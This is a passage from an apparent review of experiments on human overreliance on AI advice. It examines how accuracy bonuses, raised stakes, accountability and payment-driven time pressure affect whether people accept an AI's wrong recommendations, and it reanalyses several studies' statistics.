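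A bonus had no such effect in a more realistic task. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, had Prolific workers judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate, with or without help from an AI fact-checker. The analysis covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was not very confident. The fact-checker got 60.5% of them right, fewer than unassisted raters did. Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right.

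| What raters saw | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | Slightly lower |

All three differences are small enough to be due to chance. But each group had only about 70 raters, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. For raters without AI help, the statistics are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 8.

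Jain and colleagues measured overreliance by comparing how accurately raters with and without the AI's help judged the sentences that the AI had got wrong. The bonus did not reduce the gap between the two groups. The paper's regression estimates imply that raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts got roughly 42% of these sentences right without the bonus and 40% with it. Unassisted raters got 61.4% right without the bonus and 67.1% with it, a difference that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. If that gain is real, the bonus helped people judge these sentences only when they had not seen the AI's wrong verdict.

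Raters who could earn a bonus spent longer on each sentence, by about the same amount whatever help they had. But the bonus did not reduce overreliance, which counts against the view that people accept wrong advice mainly because checking is not worth the effort. The result fits better with the view that people anchor on the AI's answer.

The raters who had both AI help and a bonus worked a week after the others, which slightly complicates the comparison. Unassisted raters in a later round got 74.1% of the same sentences right, probably because they had more practice. The delay would therefore be more likely to exaggerate the benefit of the bonus than to hide it.

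### Paying people to decide without the AI

The bonuses described so far reward any correct answer, including one taken from the AI. Holstein and colleagues also paid people for reaching the answer themselves. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each photograph appeared with the AI's answer and its confidence, and participants could accept the answer or choose to solve the case. If they chose to solve it, the AI's answer disappeared and they picked a category from a grid.

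The researchers chose 30 photographs so that the AI was right on half of them. It was right on ten that people usually struggled with and wrong on ten that people usually did well on. On the other ten, people and the AI did about equally well. There were three groups of 60 participants, and each participant could earn up to £1.80 on top of a £1 fee.

- The baseline group earned 6 pence for each right answer, however they reached it.
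- The static bonus group earned 3 pence for each right answer and another 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the case.
- The dynamic bonus group earned 3 pence for each right answer. If they had chosen to solve the case, they earned another 6 pence on the 15 photographs where the AI's confidence was below 50%, and nothing extra on the others.

Acceptance fell from 50.5% of cases in the baseline group to 13.0% with the static bonus and 19.9% with the dynamic one. Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3% in the baseline group, 63.2% with the static bonus and 65.3% with the dynamic one, yet Holstein and colleagues report both differences from the baseline as highly significant.

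The reported statistics for accuracy cannot be right if each person counts once. A *t* statistic is a difference divided by its uncertainty, and values beyond about 2 are conventionally significant. Cohen's *d* is the same difference divided by the spread between people. With two groups of *n* people each, *t* is approximately *d* × √(*n*/2). With 60 people per group, a *d* of 0.087 gives a *t* of 0.48, but the paper reports 5.04.

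The likely cause is the weighting. Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to people who completed more cases, using the formula *n*/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is the number of cases a person completed and *p* is their accuracy or acceptance rate. For accuracy, the weight is about 110 per person. If a program treats these weights as numbers of observations, it calculates as if each group had about 6,600 members, and a *d* of 0.087 gives a *t* of about 5. The table applies the simple formula to the main results.

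| Outcome | Baseline | With bonus | Reported *t* | *t* with 60 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, static bonus | 64.3% | 63.2% | −6.0 | −0.6 |
| Accuracy, dynamic bonus | 64.3% | 65.3% | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy where people beat the AI, dynamic bonus | 49.9% | 57.3% | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Acceptance, static bonus | 50.5% | 13.0% | −133.5 | −8.7 |
| Acceptance, dynamic bonus | 50.5% | 19.9% | −97.1 | −7.3 |
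| Acceptance where people beat the AI, static bonus | 22.1% | 15.4% | −13.1 | −1.5 |
| Acceptance where people beat the AI, dynamic bonus | 22.1% | 13.1% | −20.3 | −2.4 |

The fall in overall acceptance is statistically clear, but the data don't support the claim that the dynamic bonus improved accuracy. Accuracy rose by one percentage point, with a margin of error of about four points. Even the gain of more than seven points on the photographs where people did better than the AI could be due to chance.

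The weighting also exaggerates how far acceptance fell, because people who always or never accepted the advice count the most. The fall is still large in the plain average of the acceptance rates that Holstein and colleagues report for the three kinds of photograph, which is 48% for the baseline group, 21% for the static bonus and 33% for the dynamic one.

Reduced overreliance accounted for less than half of this fall in acceptance. On the photographs where the AI was wrong and people usually did well, the baseline group already rejected 78% of the advice, and the bonuses lowered acceptance by only seven and nine points. On the photographs where the AI was right and people struggled, acceptance fell from 73% to 30% with the static bonus and to 52% with the dynamic one. Rejecting so much correct advice should have lowered accuracy, but the bonus groups did slightly better than the baseline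 group on these photographs. Many people in the bonus groups had probably clicked "solve" and then entered the answer the AI had just shown them.

### How copying defeats the bonus

Copying was the most profitable strategy under the static bonus. Holstein and colleagues had set the amounts so that accepting every answer and solving every case would pay the same, assuming that solving a case takes 20 seconds and gives the right answer half the time. The table uses their assumptions and adds copying, which they had left out of their calculation.

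| Strategy | Baseline | Static bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all 30 answers, of which 15 are right | 90 pence | 45 pence |
| Solve 15 cases honestly, of which 7.5 are right | 45 pence | 45 pence |
| Choose "solve" and enter the AI's answer 30 times | 90 pence | 90 pence |

A person who copied everything under the static bonus earned as much as a person who accepted everything in the baseline group, for the price of some extra clicks. The threshold shows why the scheme gave people no better reason to think. A copied answer earns both the reward γ and the solving bonus θ whenever the AI is right. Leaving out the effort of the clicks, copying is at least as good as solving when

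P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + θ).

With 3 pence for each part, γ + θ is 6 pence, so the threshold is the same as the baseline group's. For a person who gets 80% of cases right alone at an effort cost of 2 pence, it is 0.47.

The dynamic bonus does change the threshold. A right answer is worth 9 pence where the AI is unsure and 3 pence elsewhere, which gives the same person thresholds of 0.58 and 0.13. In effect, the bonus pays more for accuracy on the cases where a second opinion is most useful, whether or not anyone solves them independently. An employer could do the same by paying more for right answers on those cases, without rewarding a click on "solve".

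Participants' behaviour and comments suggest that they noticed the opportunity. Answers that matched the AI's after a choice to solve made up 45% under the static bonus, 32% under the dynamic one and 17% in the baseline group. One participant explained, "I would tend to solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus", even when the AI was right. These rates overstate copying, because they include people who worked out the same answer themselves. Someone who solved all 30 cases alone, and was right on half of the 15 that the AI got right, would match the AI on a quarter of the cases.

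Holstein and colleagues relate the problem to an older result in employment economics, that workers with several duties may neglect those their pay does not reward. Here the bonus rewarded the choice to solve, a visible sign of independence, and participants made that choice. Such a bonus is harder to exploit if people must commit to an answer before they see the advice, as participants in the apartment experiment did.

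People who could earn the dynamic bonus also worked more slowly, completing 23.6 photographs on average against 25.4 in the baseline group, and they reported a higher mental load. Multiplying the average number completed by accuracy gives about 15.4 right answers per person with the dynamic bonus and 16.3 in the baseline group. The difference in speed may be due to chance, but an organisation that needs its cases finished would want to know the number of right answers as well as the percentage.

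### Why the results disagree

The four recent experiments differ in several respects at once, so any explanation of their disagreement is tentative.

| Experiment | Accuracy of the advice | Did more effort help? | Pay comparison | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greiner and colleagues | Far better than people | Not on first estimates | Fixed pay or incentives, different people | More weight on good advice |
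| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Similar to people | Probably, since anyone can trace a path | 1 or 50 cents per right answer, same people | Fewer errors accepted |
| Jain and colleagues | Worse than people on the sentences analysed | Only without AI help, if at all | With or without a bonus, different people | No reduction in overreliance |
| Holstein and colleagues | Half right, by design | Unclear | Pay for accuracy or also for solving, different people | Less acceptance, much of it replaced by copying |

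The accuracy of the advice can explain the direction of some effects, but not all. Pay moved people towards right answers by making them rely more on an algorithm that was much better than they were, and less on maze suggestions that were wrong. In the older experiments, the rule was also good, but money made people use it less. The fact-checkers fit this explanation even less well. They were more accurate than the AI on the sentences in question, so they had much to gain from resisting it, but the bonus did not help them do so.

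A better explanation is whether extra effort can improve the answer. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* found that performance pay improves only work that responds to effort, and Holstein and colleagues make the same point about bonuses in general. A wrong path in a maze crosses a wall, so anyone can find the error by following the path. But a rater who spends another minute on the AI's reasoning about a disputed fact may simply become more familiar with a bad argument. This would explain why the bonus slowed all the raters but may have helped only those who weren't shown a wrong verdict.

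When effort cannot improve the answer, higher pay may lead people to try to outguess a good rule, as in the example of the person who gets 58% right, or to decide that the algorithm is more accurate than they are. Their choice probably depends on how highly they rate their own judgment. Greiner and colleagues' participants were pricing apartments, a task many people would admit to being unsure about.

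Holstein and colleagues' experiment differs from the others in the behaviour it rewarded. A bonus for solving a case reduces acceptance almost by definition, because participants lose the bonus if they accept the AI's answer. The drop of 30 or more percentage points is therefore a poor guide to the effect of an accuracy bonus. Accuracy bonuses may also work differently from deductions for errors, which people may experience as a threat.

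Bonus size explains little of the difference between the two studies' results. The larger reward in the maze study was up to $4.00, the usual fee for a whole session in that series of experiments. The fact-checking bonus doubled a rater's hourly pay, a similar increase, but had no clear effect on overreliance.

The fact-checking bonus was all or nothing, however, which may have made it a weaker incentive than its size suggests. A rater who gets 70% of sentences right has only an 11% chance of reaching 80% over 36 ratings, about the average in these experiments. Over six ratings, the minimum, the chance is 42%, because luck matters more in a short run. Many raters could therefore expect little benefit from slightly more care, and a rater at the 70% level who wanted the bonus would have had a better chance by rating as few sentences as possible. The raters' slower pace could reflect either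 careful work or this strategy.

Bonuses may also have had less effect on the fact-checkers because they already wanted to be accurate. Jain and colleagues told all raters why checking AI-generated claims matters and asked them to put quality before quantity.

Only Vasconcelos and colleagues varied each participant's pay, because people judge a payment against a reference point, such as the rate they have just received. Yin, Chen and Sun found the same in crowdwork: the size of the bonus alone had no effect, but workers did better when it rose from one task to the next and worse when it fell. The maze result may therefore show how people divide their effort between well-paid and badly paid cases, rather than how hard they work when everyone's pay goes up.

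Experiments that pay separate groups differently avoid this problem, but they need many more participants to detect small effects. Greiner and colleagues found an increase of about 0.09 in the weight of advice among nearly a thousand people who received advice. A change of similar size among 70 fact-checkers per group could easily have gone unnoticed. Comparisons between people are the more relevant evidence for an employer who plans to raise an accuracy bonus for all staff. So far, they suggest modest changes in reliance and little reliable gain in accuracy.

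## Stakes: money, described harm, physical risk and accountability

The accuracy bonuses in experiments on overreliance are small compared with what a doctor or a pilot can lose through a mistake. An obvious objection to these experiments is that people would check AI advice more carefully if more depended on it. Researchers have tried to test this by raising the stakes in very different ways, including larger bonuses, frightening scenarios, simulated falls and being judged by a possible employer.

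### Five kinds of stakes

At least five things go by the name of stakes in this research:

- The participant's own money, such as a bonus that shrinks with each error.
- Described harm, where a story tells participants that a wrong decision would hurt someone. Nobody is hurt, so any effect comes from imagination.
- Physical risk to the participant, real or simulated.
- Accountability, which means having to answer for a decision to someone whose opinion matters.
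- Real harm to a third party, such as a patient who receives the wrong treatment.

All five can make a right answer worth more than a wrong one to the decision-maker, and in the acceptance threshold this difference makes checking worthwhile. Harm to a third party increases the difference only if the decision-maker cares about the victim or is held accountable for the harm.

The kinds of stakes can occur separately. For example, a radiologist might read archived X-rays with an AI aid for a research fee, while a crowdworker might label images on a platform that can suspend careless workers.

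| Kind of stake | Radiologist reading archived films | Crowdworker who can be suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Own money | A fee, usually fixed | The payment, plus income from future jobs |
| Described harm | Only if the researchers add a story | Only if the researchers add a story |
| Physical risk | None | None |
| Accountability | Little, if the results are anonymous | To the researcher and the platform |
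| Real harm to a third party | None, since the patients' care no longer depends on the reading | Usually none |

Recruiting professionals adds skill to an experiment without necessarily adding stakes. A radiologist works in a high-stakes profession, but little depends on the decisions they make in a study. A crowdworker could lose part of their income if suspended, even when the task itself is trivial.

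### The argument that higher stakes improve reliance

Before an experiment on diagnosing an invented disease, Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, predicted that people with more at stake would take longer over their diagnoses, trust the AI less, accept fewer of its errors and be more accurate. The reasoning behind such predictions has four steps:

1. People notice the higher stakes and take them seriously.
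2. They put more effort into each decision as a result.
3. The extra effort helps them tell right advice from wrong.
4. They do best for themselves by deciding correctly, rather than by looking careful or having someone else to blame.

If any of these steps fails, higher stakes may leave reliance unchanged or make it worse.

### Making participants feel the stakes

Johnson recruited 60 people on Prolific and analysed the results of 52. Participants looked at images, presented as X-rays, of creatures built from blocks and decided whether each creature had a bone disease, defined as at least two symptoms from a list. They judged 40 images alone and then the same 40 in a different order with an AI system's diagnosis, which was right for 28 of them. The two groups differed in several ways.

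| | Low stakes (24 people) | Raised stakes (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The disease | Mild, with low-risk treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive treatment and a warning on the screen |
| Bonus at risk | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed for the full bonus | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy at which the reduction stopped | 60% | 75% |

The story, the size of the bonus and the target all changed together, so the experiment cannot show which of them influenced people. Johnson paid everyone the full £4.50 regardless of their diagnoses but revealed this only after the task, so it should not have affected their decisions unless some participants doubted the threat of losing money.

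It is also unclear whether the groups felt different stakes. When Johnson asked how important the task was, the median answer in both groups was 5 on a five-point scale, and the groups did not differ reliably. Because the low-stakes group's median was already at the top of the scale, the other group's median could not be higher.

In a virtual-reality experiment at Humboldt University in Berlin, 65 participants stood in a simulated capsule either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. They had to diagnose the atmosphere outside and coat a ramp with the right protective alloy before walking out on it. With the wrong alloy the ramp cracked, and anyone who did not hurry back fell. One group had an aid that named the exact condition and the alloy, while the other had an aid that only narrowed the possibilities. Both groups rated the greater height as riskier, although the sense of risk faded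 with repetition.

People whose aid gave a full diagnosis checked more of the instrument readings at a height of 70 metres than at half a metre, and took longer per trial (42.6 against 38.7 seconds). Even at 70 metres they checked less than the group with the weaker aid, who needed the readings to reach a diagnosis. Ratings of trust in the aid did not change with height, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect.

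This supports the first two steps of the argument, because people felt the risk and put in more effort. It cannot support the third, because the aid was always right, so checking it more often could not prevent an error. The design may also exaggerate the effect of danger, because everyone alternated between the two heights, as participants in the maze experiment did between low and high pay. The researchers excluded three people who never checked a reading, although such people would accept every error a faulty aid made.

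### More effort without fewer errors

In Johnson's experiment, the raised-stakes group took longer to make diagnoses with the AI's help and accepted more of its wrong diagnoses, and their accuracy did not improve. The difference in overreliance had an effect size *r* of 0.27, where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation of the groups.

Both results are statistically fragile. With 52 people, an *r* of 0.27 gives a *p*-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Johnson also reports a significant difference in time, with a *d* of 0.44, but in groups of 24 and 28 people this gives a *t* of only about 1.6, below the roughly 2 needed for significance. The experiment is better evidence that raised stakes produced no large improvement than that they made overreliance worse.

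Even the lack of improvement is surprising, given the payment rules. Someone who accepted every diagnosis would have got 70% right. If the bonus shrank evenly to zero between the two accuracy limits, that person would have expected £1.00 in the low-stakes group and nothing in the raised-stakes group. Participants could have learned roughly how reliable the AI was from the 20 practice images, where they saw the correct answers and the AI was right on 14.

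Johnson suggests that people who could not verify their own judgment deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps to share the responsibility. The 90% target could also explain the deference, since participants who doubted they could reach it alone may have seen the AI as their best chance, even though following it blindly would have earned nothing.

According to Johnson's abstract, people in the raised-stakes condition deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but the paper's estimates support a weaker claim. In the low-stakes group, an increase of one standard deviation in decision time was associated with about 3.1 times the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice. In the raised-stakes group, that ratio is multiplied by 0.32, which gives almost exactly 1, meaning that taking longer was associated with almost no change in the odds. Neither result shows what extra thinking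 does, because people choose how long to spend and tend to spend longest on the cases they find hardest.

A much larger experiment tested whether stakes reduce errors of judgment when no AI is involved. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, offered 1,236 students in Nairobi either a standard laboratory bonus of up to $1.30 or one of up to $130, more than the typical student in the sample had to live on in a month. The laboratory's strict rule against deceiving participants made the offer believable. Every student also answered a set of questions without a bonus.

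The students worked on well-known problems that people tend to get wrong. One of them concerned a test for breast cancer. About 1% of the women screened have the disease, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who do not. The chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%,

but most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is. Another problem tested anchoring, which is also one of the explanations for why people accept an AI system's wrong answers.

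Students spent about 40% longer on the problems when offered the very large bonus, while the standard bonus did not change the time they took. But in five of the six tasks, they made errors about as often with the large bonus as with the standard one. The sample was big enough to rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. Even with $130 at stake, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong.

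Students improved only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The intuitive answer for the ball's price is 10 shillings, but a quick check shows that it is 5. Enke and colleagues suggest that high stakes make people rely less on intuition, but that many problems require a way of thinking that more effort doesn't produce.

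The same distinction would explain why higher pay reduced overreliance in the mazes but not in fact-checking. Higher stakes should likewise help most where people can spot the AI system's error by looking carefully, although the Nairobi experiment cannot confirm this because it did not include advice.

Enke and colleagues also asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics to predict the results. On average, the forecasters expected participants' performance to improve by 25% from no bonus to the standard bonus, and by another 25% from the standard bonus to the very large one. People trained in this field greatly overestimated the effect of bonuses, so the common assumption that real stakes would eliminate overreliance also deserves some suspicion.

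Very high stakes may even reduce performance. *Incentives*, a chapter of online course notes by Collins, summarises an experiment by Ariely and colleagues in rural India, where people played games of memory, concentration and problem solving for bonuses worth about a day's, two weeks' or five months' pay. The groups offered the two smaller bonuses performed about equally well, and the group offered the largest performed worst. Pressure of this kind can lead to the same observable error as careless acceptance of AI advice, although the two have little in common.

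### Accountability for the outcome

Much of the research on accountability concerns dealings between people, but in the 1990s researchers also tested whether it reduces automation bias in simulated cockpits. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, either by missing a problem that the aid fails to report or by following an instruction that other information contradicts. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes how often this happens when participants have nothing at stake beyond a course requirement. Eighty undergraduates did simplified flying tasks, half of them with an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted six times. The students with the aid knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid could be wrong, but on average they followed 3.9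 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

Related work suggests that feeling accountable reduces such errors. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), people in a simulated cockpit who saw themselves as accountable were less prone to the bias. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes how students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

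However, in *Automation bias*, a simulator study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Only the pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever they had been told, double-checked more and made fewer errors. Because that feeling was not randomly assigned, these may simply have been conscientious pilots who would have checked the automation anyway.

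Imposed accountability has seemed more effective with students. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 undergraduates identified friends and enemies in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were accountable for their performance. A thesis by Wilkins also cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability improves performance.

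One possible reason for the difference is that pilots already feel responsible for flying safely, so a researcher's instruction adds little, while students in a laboratory do not start with that habit. If so, students who are held accountable may behave more like professionals than students who are left anonymous. The evidence is thin, though, because the 52 students were spread over four conditions, with only about 13 in each.

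### Accountability for relying on the AI

People held accountable for accuracy have a reason to use good advice and reject bad advice. At work, however, managers and colleagues may also judge how someone reached a decision. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) tested what happens when a possible employer can see how much people rely on an AI system.

Almog hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. For each image, they chose a category, then saw the AI's recommendation and could switch to it if it differed. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. The job paid a flat $10, and 30% of the workers would be offered the same job again at double the pay, selected partly on scores from a human resources specialist.

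The specialist saw how many of each worker's final answers were right and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew that the specialist was to judge only how accurate they would be in another session of the same task with the same AI's help, so they had no official reason to hide their reliance.

Workers switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of images when the specialist could not see it and 26.2% when the specialist could. Their accuracy was lower when the specialist could see it, falling from 79.1% to 76.4%. They also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were equally accurate in both conditions, so most of the switches they avoided would have corrected a mistake. Accepting every recommendation would have given 85% accuracy.

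Almog explains the result with a model in which workers expect the evaluator to penalise visible reliance. In the notation of the acceptance threshold, and leaving out effort, a worker whose reliance is hidden accepts the advice when P_AI ≥ P_H. If each visible switch costs the worker as much as a fraction ρ (rho) of a wrong answer, they accept only when

P_AI ≥ P_H + ρ.

The desire to avoid effort makes people accept advice that is worse than their own judgment, and the fear of looking dependent makes them reject advice that is better. These effects can cancel out, so a worker who seems to rely on the AI about the right amount may be equally influenced by both.

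A later stage of the experiment provides an estimate of the penalty. Rehired workers rated other workers' records, knowing they would probably be paired with someone they rated highly and earn money for that person's right answers. They penalised three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer, which puts ρ at about a third. If the AI is right 85% of the time, a worker who expects this penalty would accept its advice only when their own chance of being right is about 52% or less. A worker who is 70% sure of their answer would keep it, although the AI is more likely to be right.

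In a third group, Almog told the specialist that all the workers were carefully screened and had good records, and let the workers know this, but the workers still avoided visible reliance just as much. When workers could choose a phrase for their public feedback, those who expected the feedback to show their use of AI were more than twice as likely to choose one about confidence in their own judgment. Workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves more than looking lazy or unskilled.

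The workers in Almog's experiment relied too little on an AI that was better than they were. With a less accurate AI, the same reluctance would prevent some overreliance, but only by luck, because the workers did not become better at telling which recommendations were wrong. The fourth step of the argument, that people do best for themselves by deciding correctly, fails here even though the specialist's instructions were designed to make it true. It is probably even less reliable in ordinary workplaces, where employees have to guess what their managers value.

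Expecting blame may also push users toward or away from AI advice. According to *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022), managers and other observers may hold users responsible for a bad outcome even if the users were right to trust the system. A doctor who expects this has a reason to override good advice. If the hospital expects its staff to follow the AI, accepting the advice would be safer for the doctor's career, even when it looks wrong. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often increases effort and improves decisions, but that people who try to anticipate a third party's preferences sometimes decide less well.

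### Harm to other people

To see whether higher stakes make people check more carefully, researchers can let one participant's mistake cost another participant money, but they cannot let participants misdiagnose real patients. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) used monetary stakes of this kind and found that people followed AI advice against their own assessment, at a cost to themselves and others.

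Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner (2023) explain the game in *Overtrust in Algorithms*, in an outline of what appears to be the same project. An investor either keeps a sum of money or sends all of it to a partner, which triples the amount. The partner then either returns half or keeps everything. Players meet a new partner in each of several rounds. Once during the game, the investor receives advice from either an AI system or an expert, based on the new partner's past behaviour. If the investor starts with £1, the outcomes are as follows.

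| Investor | Partner | Investor ends with | Partner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the money | No choice to make | £1.00 | Nothing |
| Sends it | Returns half | £1.50 | £1.50 |
| Sends it | Keeps everything | Nothing | £3.00 |

An investor who cares only about money should send the £1 if the partner returns half at least two-thirds of the time. If the AI wrongly warns against a partner who would have returned half, an investor who follows the advice misses out on 50 pence and the partner misses out on £1.50. Most of the harm falls on the partner, who never saw the advice. If the AI wrongly advises sending the money, an investor who follows the advice loses £1 and the partner gains £3.

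Nobody knows in advance what the partner will do, so Schreck and colleagues could not just count accepted errors. They planned to treat advice as an opportunity for overtrust if it contradicted the investor's own intuition, or what most players without advice would have done in the same position. This standard is looser than the overreliance rate, because someone who follows a surprising recommendation may reasonably think the AI has noticed a pattern in the partner's past decisions, though with only one piece of advice they have no track record to support that belief.

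Klingbeil and colleagues found that people relied too much on AI advice even when doing so cost another person real money. Their result does not show whether the risk to someone else made people more careful, which would require comparing the same decision with and without another person's money at stake. The people who lost money in the game were also strangers, the sums were small, and investors may have seen them as opponents rather than as people in their care. Clinicians have duties to their patients that players in a game do not have to each other, so their use of AI aids has to be studied where those duties apply.

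## Time pressure created by payment

Clinicians often work under time pressure. Crowdworkers usually have no deadline, but a fixed payment gives them a reason to hurry, because they earn more per hour if they finish sooner.

### What it costs to check

Suppose a study pays a flat $3 for 18 decisions made with an AI system's advice. A participant who accepts all the advice without checking it finishes in 8 minutes and earns $22.50 an hour. Checking adds 40 seconds to each decision, or 12 minutes in all, so a participant who checks everything takes 20 minutes and earns $9 an hour.

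If a person's time is worth $9 an hour, a 40-second check costs them 10 cents. In the maze experiment that varied pay, a right answer earned either 1 cent or 50 cents. The 1-cent reward would not cover the check, but the 50-cent reward would if the check corrected a wrong answer.

But participants do not know beforehand which advice is wrong, so they also spend time checking advice that is right. If the advice is right 70% of the time and a check catches every error, ten checks cost $1 in time and produce three more right answers, worth 3 cents at the lower reward and $1.50 at the higher. If the advice is right 90% of the time, ten checks produce only one more right answer, so even the 50-cent reward doesn't cover their cost.

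Time is one part of the effort cost in the acceptance threshold, and its value differs between people. Someone who could earn $22.50 an hour on other studies gives up 25 cents with each 40-second check, while someone with no other work gives up only free time.

A piece rate can make hurrying even more attractive, because participants who finish one item sooner can start the next paid item sooner. The table shows hourly earnings for the same work when the advice is right 70% of the time. In 20 minutes, a participant can make 45 decisions without checking the advice or 18 with checking.

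| Payment | Hourly earnings, checking nothing | Hourly earnings, checking everything |
|---|---|---|
| $3 for 18 decisions | $22.50 | $9.00 |
| 10 cents per decision, no limit on number | $13.50 | $5.40 |
| 10 cents per right answer, no limit on number | $9.45 | $5.40 |
| 10 cents per right answer, minus 20 cents per error, no limit on number | $1.35 | $5.40 |

Paying only for right answers still gives participants an incentive to hurry, however high the rate. The 45 unchecked decisions produce about 31 right answers, and the 18 checked ones produce 18. In this example, participants earn more by checking only if an error costs them more than a right answer earns. An accuracy bonus on a fixed number of decisions avoids this problem because participants cannot make up for their errors by doing more items.

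### Where the pressure comes from

The participants in this example choose to hurry and can slow down whenever they like. Time limits set by an experimenter and the workload of a job create different kinds of pressure.

| Source of pressure | Who sets the pace | What an extra minute costs |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The worker | The worker's own earnings or free time |
| Experimental limit | The researcher | A bonus, the sight of the case, or nothing at all |
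| Workload | The employer and the number of cases | Time for other cases, for rest or for going home |

Researchers have mostly studied time limits, which they can assign at random, but they cannot randomly assign a worker's wish to finish early. The evidence on hurrying for pay is therefore indirect.

### A deadline tied to the bonus

Haduong and Smith, in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, came closest to testing pressure from payment, because participants who missed their deadline lost only money. They asked 302 Prolific workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing the AI's verdict. Each person judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules, in random order:

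- 50 cents for each right answer.
- 50 cents for each right answer and a deduction of 80 cents for each wrong one.
- 50 cents for each right answer given within 30 seconds, and nothing for later ones.

People took about 20 seconds per review under the deadline and about 30 seconds under the other rules. They could have used the remaining ten seconds without losing money. Haduong and Smith attribute the rush to anxiety about running out of time.

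In the paper's statistical model, pressure had no clear effect on RAIR, but it was associated with roughly 15% lower RSR and about 3% lower accuracy. The model treats the three payment rules as a single variable, so it can't separate the effect of the deadline from that of the deductions. The rates for individuals are also very rough, because each person saw only four reviews with wrong advice under each rule, and RSR counts only those the person had first judged correctly, which would be about two.

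In direct comparisons, the deadline had the clearest effect among the third of participants who also read a short explanation by ChatGPT. In this group, RAIR and RSR were both lower under the deadline than under the plain bonus, which suggests that participants became worse at telling right advice from wrong. Haduong and Smith conclude that hurried people relied more on the AI, and one participant reported simply accepting its verdict in the timed cases. But following the AI more often would, by itself, have raised RAIR, because participants would have accepted more good advice along with the bad.

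The deductions raised the pay gap between a right and a wrong answer from 50 cents to $1.30, and people spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice. But reliance did not improve overall. RSR fell by 6% among people who saw no explanation and by 8% among those who read ChatGPT's explanation. It stayed the same among those who saw highlights of the words that had influenced the AI's verdict.

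Participants had little to gain from taking care on this task. People can distinguish these genuine and fake reviews only about 55% of the time, and the researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on only half of them. Under the deduction rule, someone who is right 55% of the time loses about 8.5 cents per review on average (0.55 × 50 − 0.45 × 80). As with the fact-checkers, higher pay led participants to spend more time but did not improve their judgment.

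A guaranteed wage also weakened the incentives. Haduong and Smith paid $6 plus bonuses and topped up anyone who earned less than $20 an hour. A participant who took half an hour therefore received at least $10, so bonuses totaling less than $4 did not change their pay. The guarantee also gave slow workers no reason to speed up. It probably mattered only to the lowest earners, since average pay was $33 an hour.

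An earlier version of the paper used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowdwork site, and reported that time pressure improved people's use of the advice. This result did not hold in the Prolific sample.

### Hurry and the order of the advice

A countdown can change behaviour even if there is no penalty for ignoring it. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked Prolific workers to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The second-best medicine earned half a point.

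The second of their two experiments had 316 participants. Some saw a clock that showed the time left in the session and another that counted down from 60 seconds for each patient. The second clock turned red at zero, but nothing else happened. The payment hardly rewarded speed. Everyone received $7 for a session with a fixed block of 20 minutes, and the best performer in each group won another $3.

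| Help from the AI | Clocks | Seconds per patient | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 86 | 66% | – |
| None | Yes | 44 | 51% | – |
| Advice with the question | No | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| Advice with the question | Yes | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | No | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| Advice after a first answer | Yes | 55 | 76% | 44% |

The overreliance rate here is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people accepted. The clocks raised this rate by 18 percentage points when the advice came with the question, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. The increase was smaller when people had to give their own answer first.

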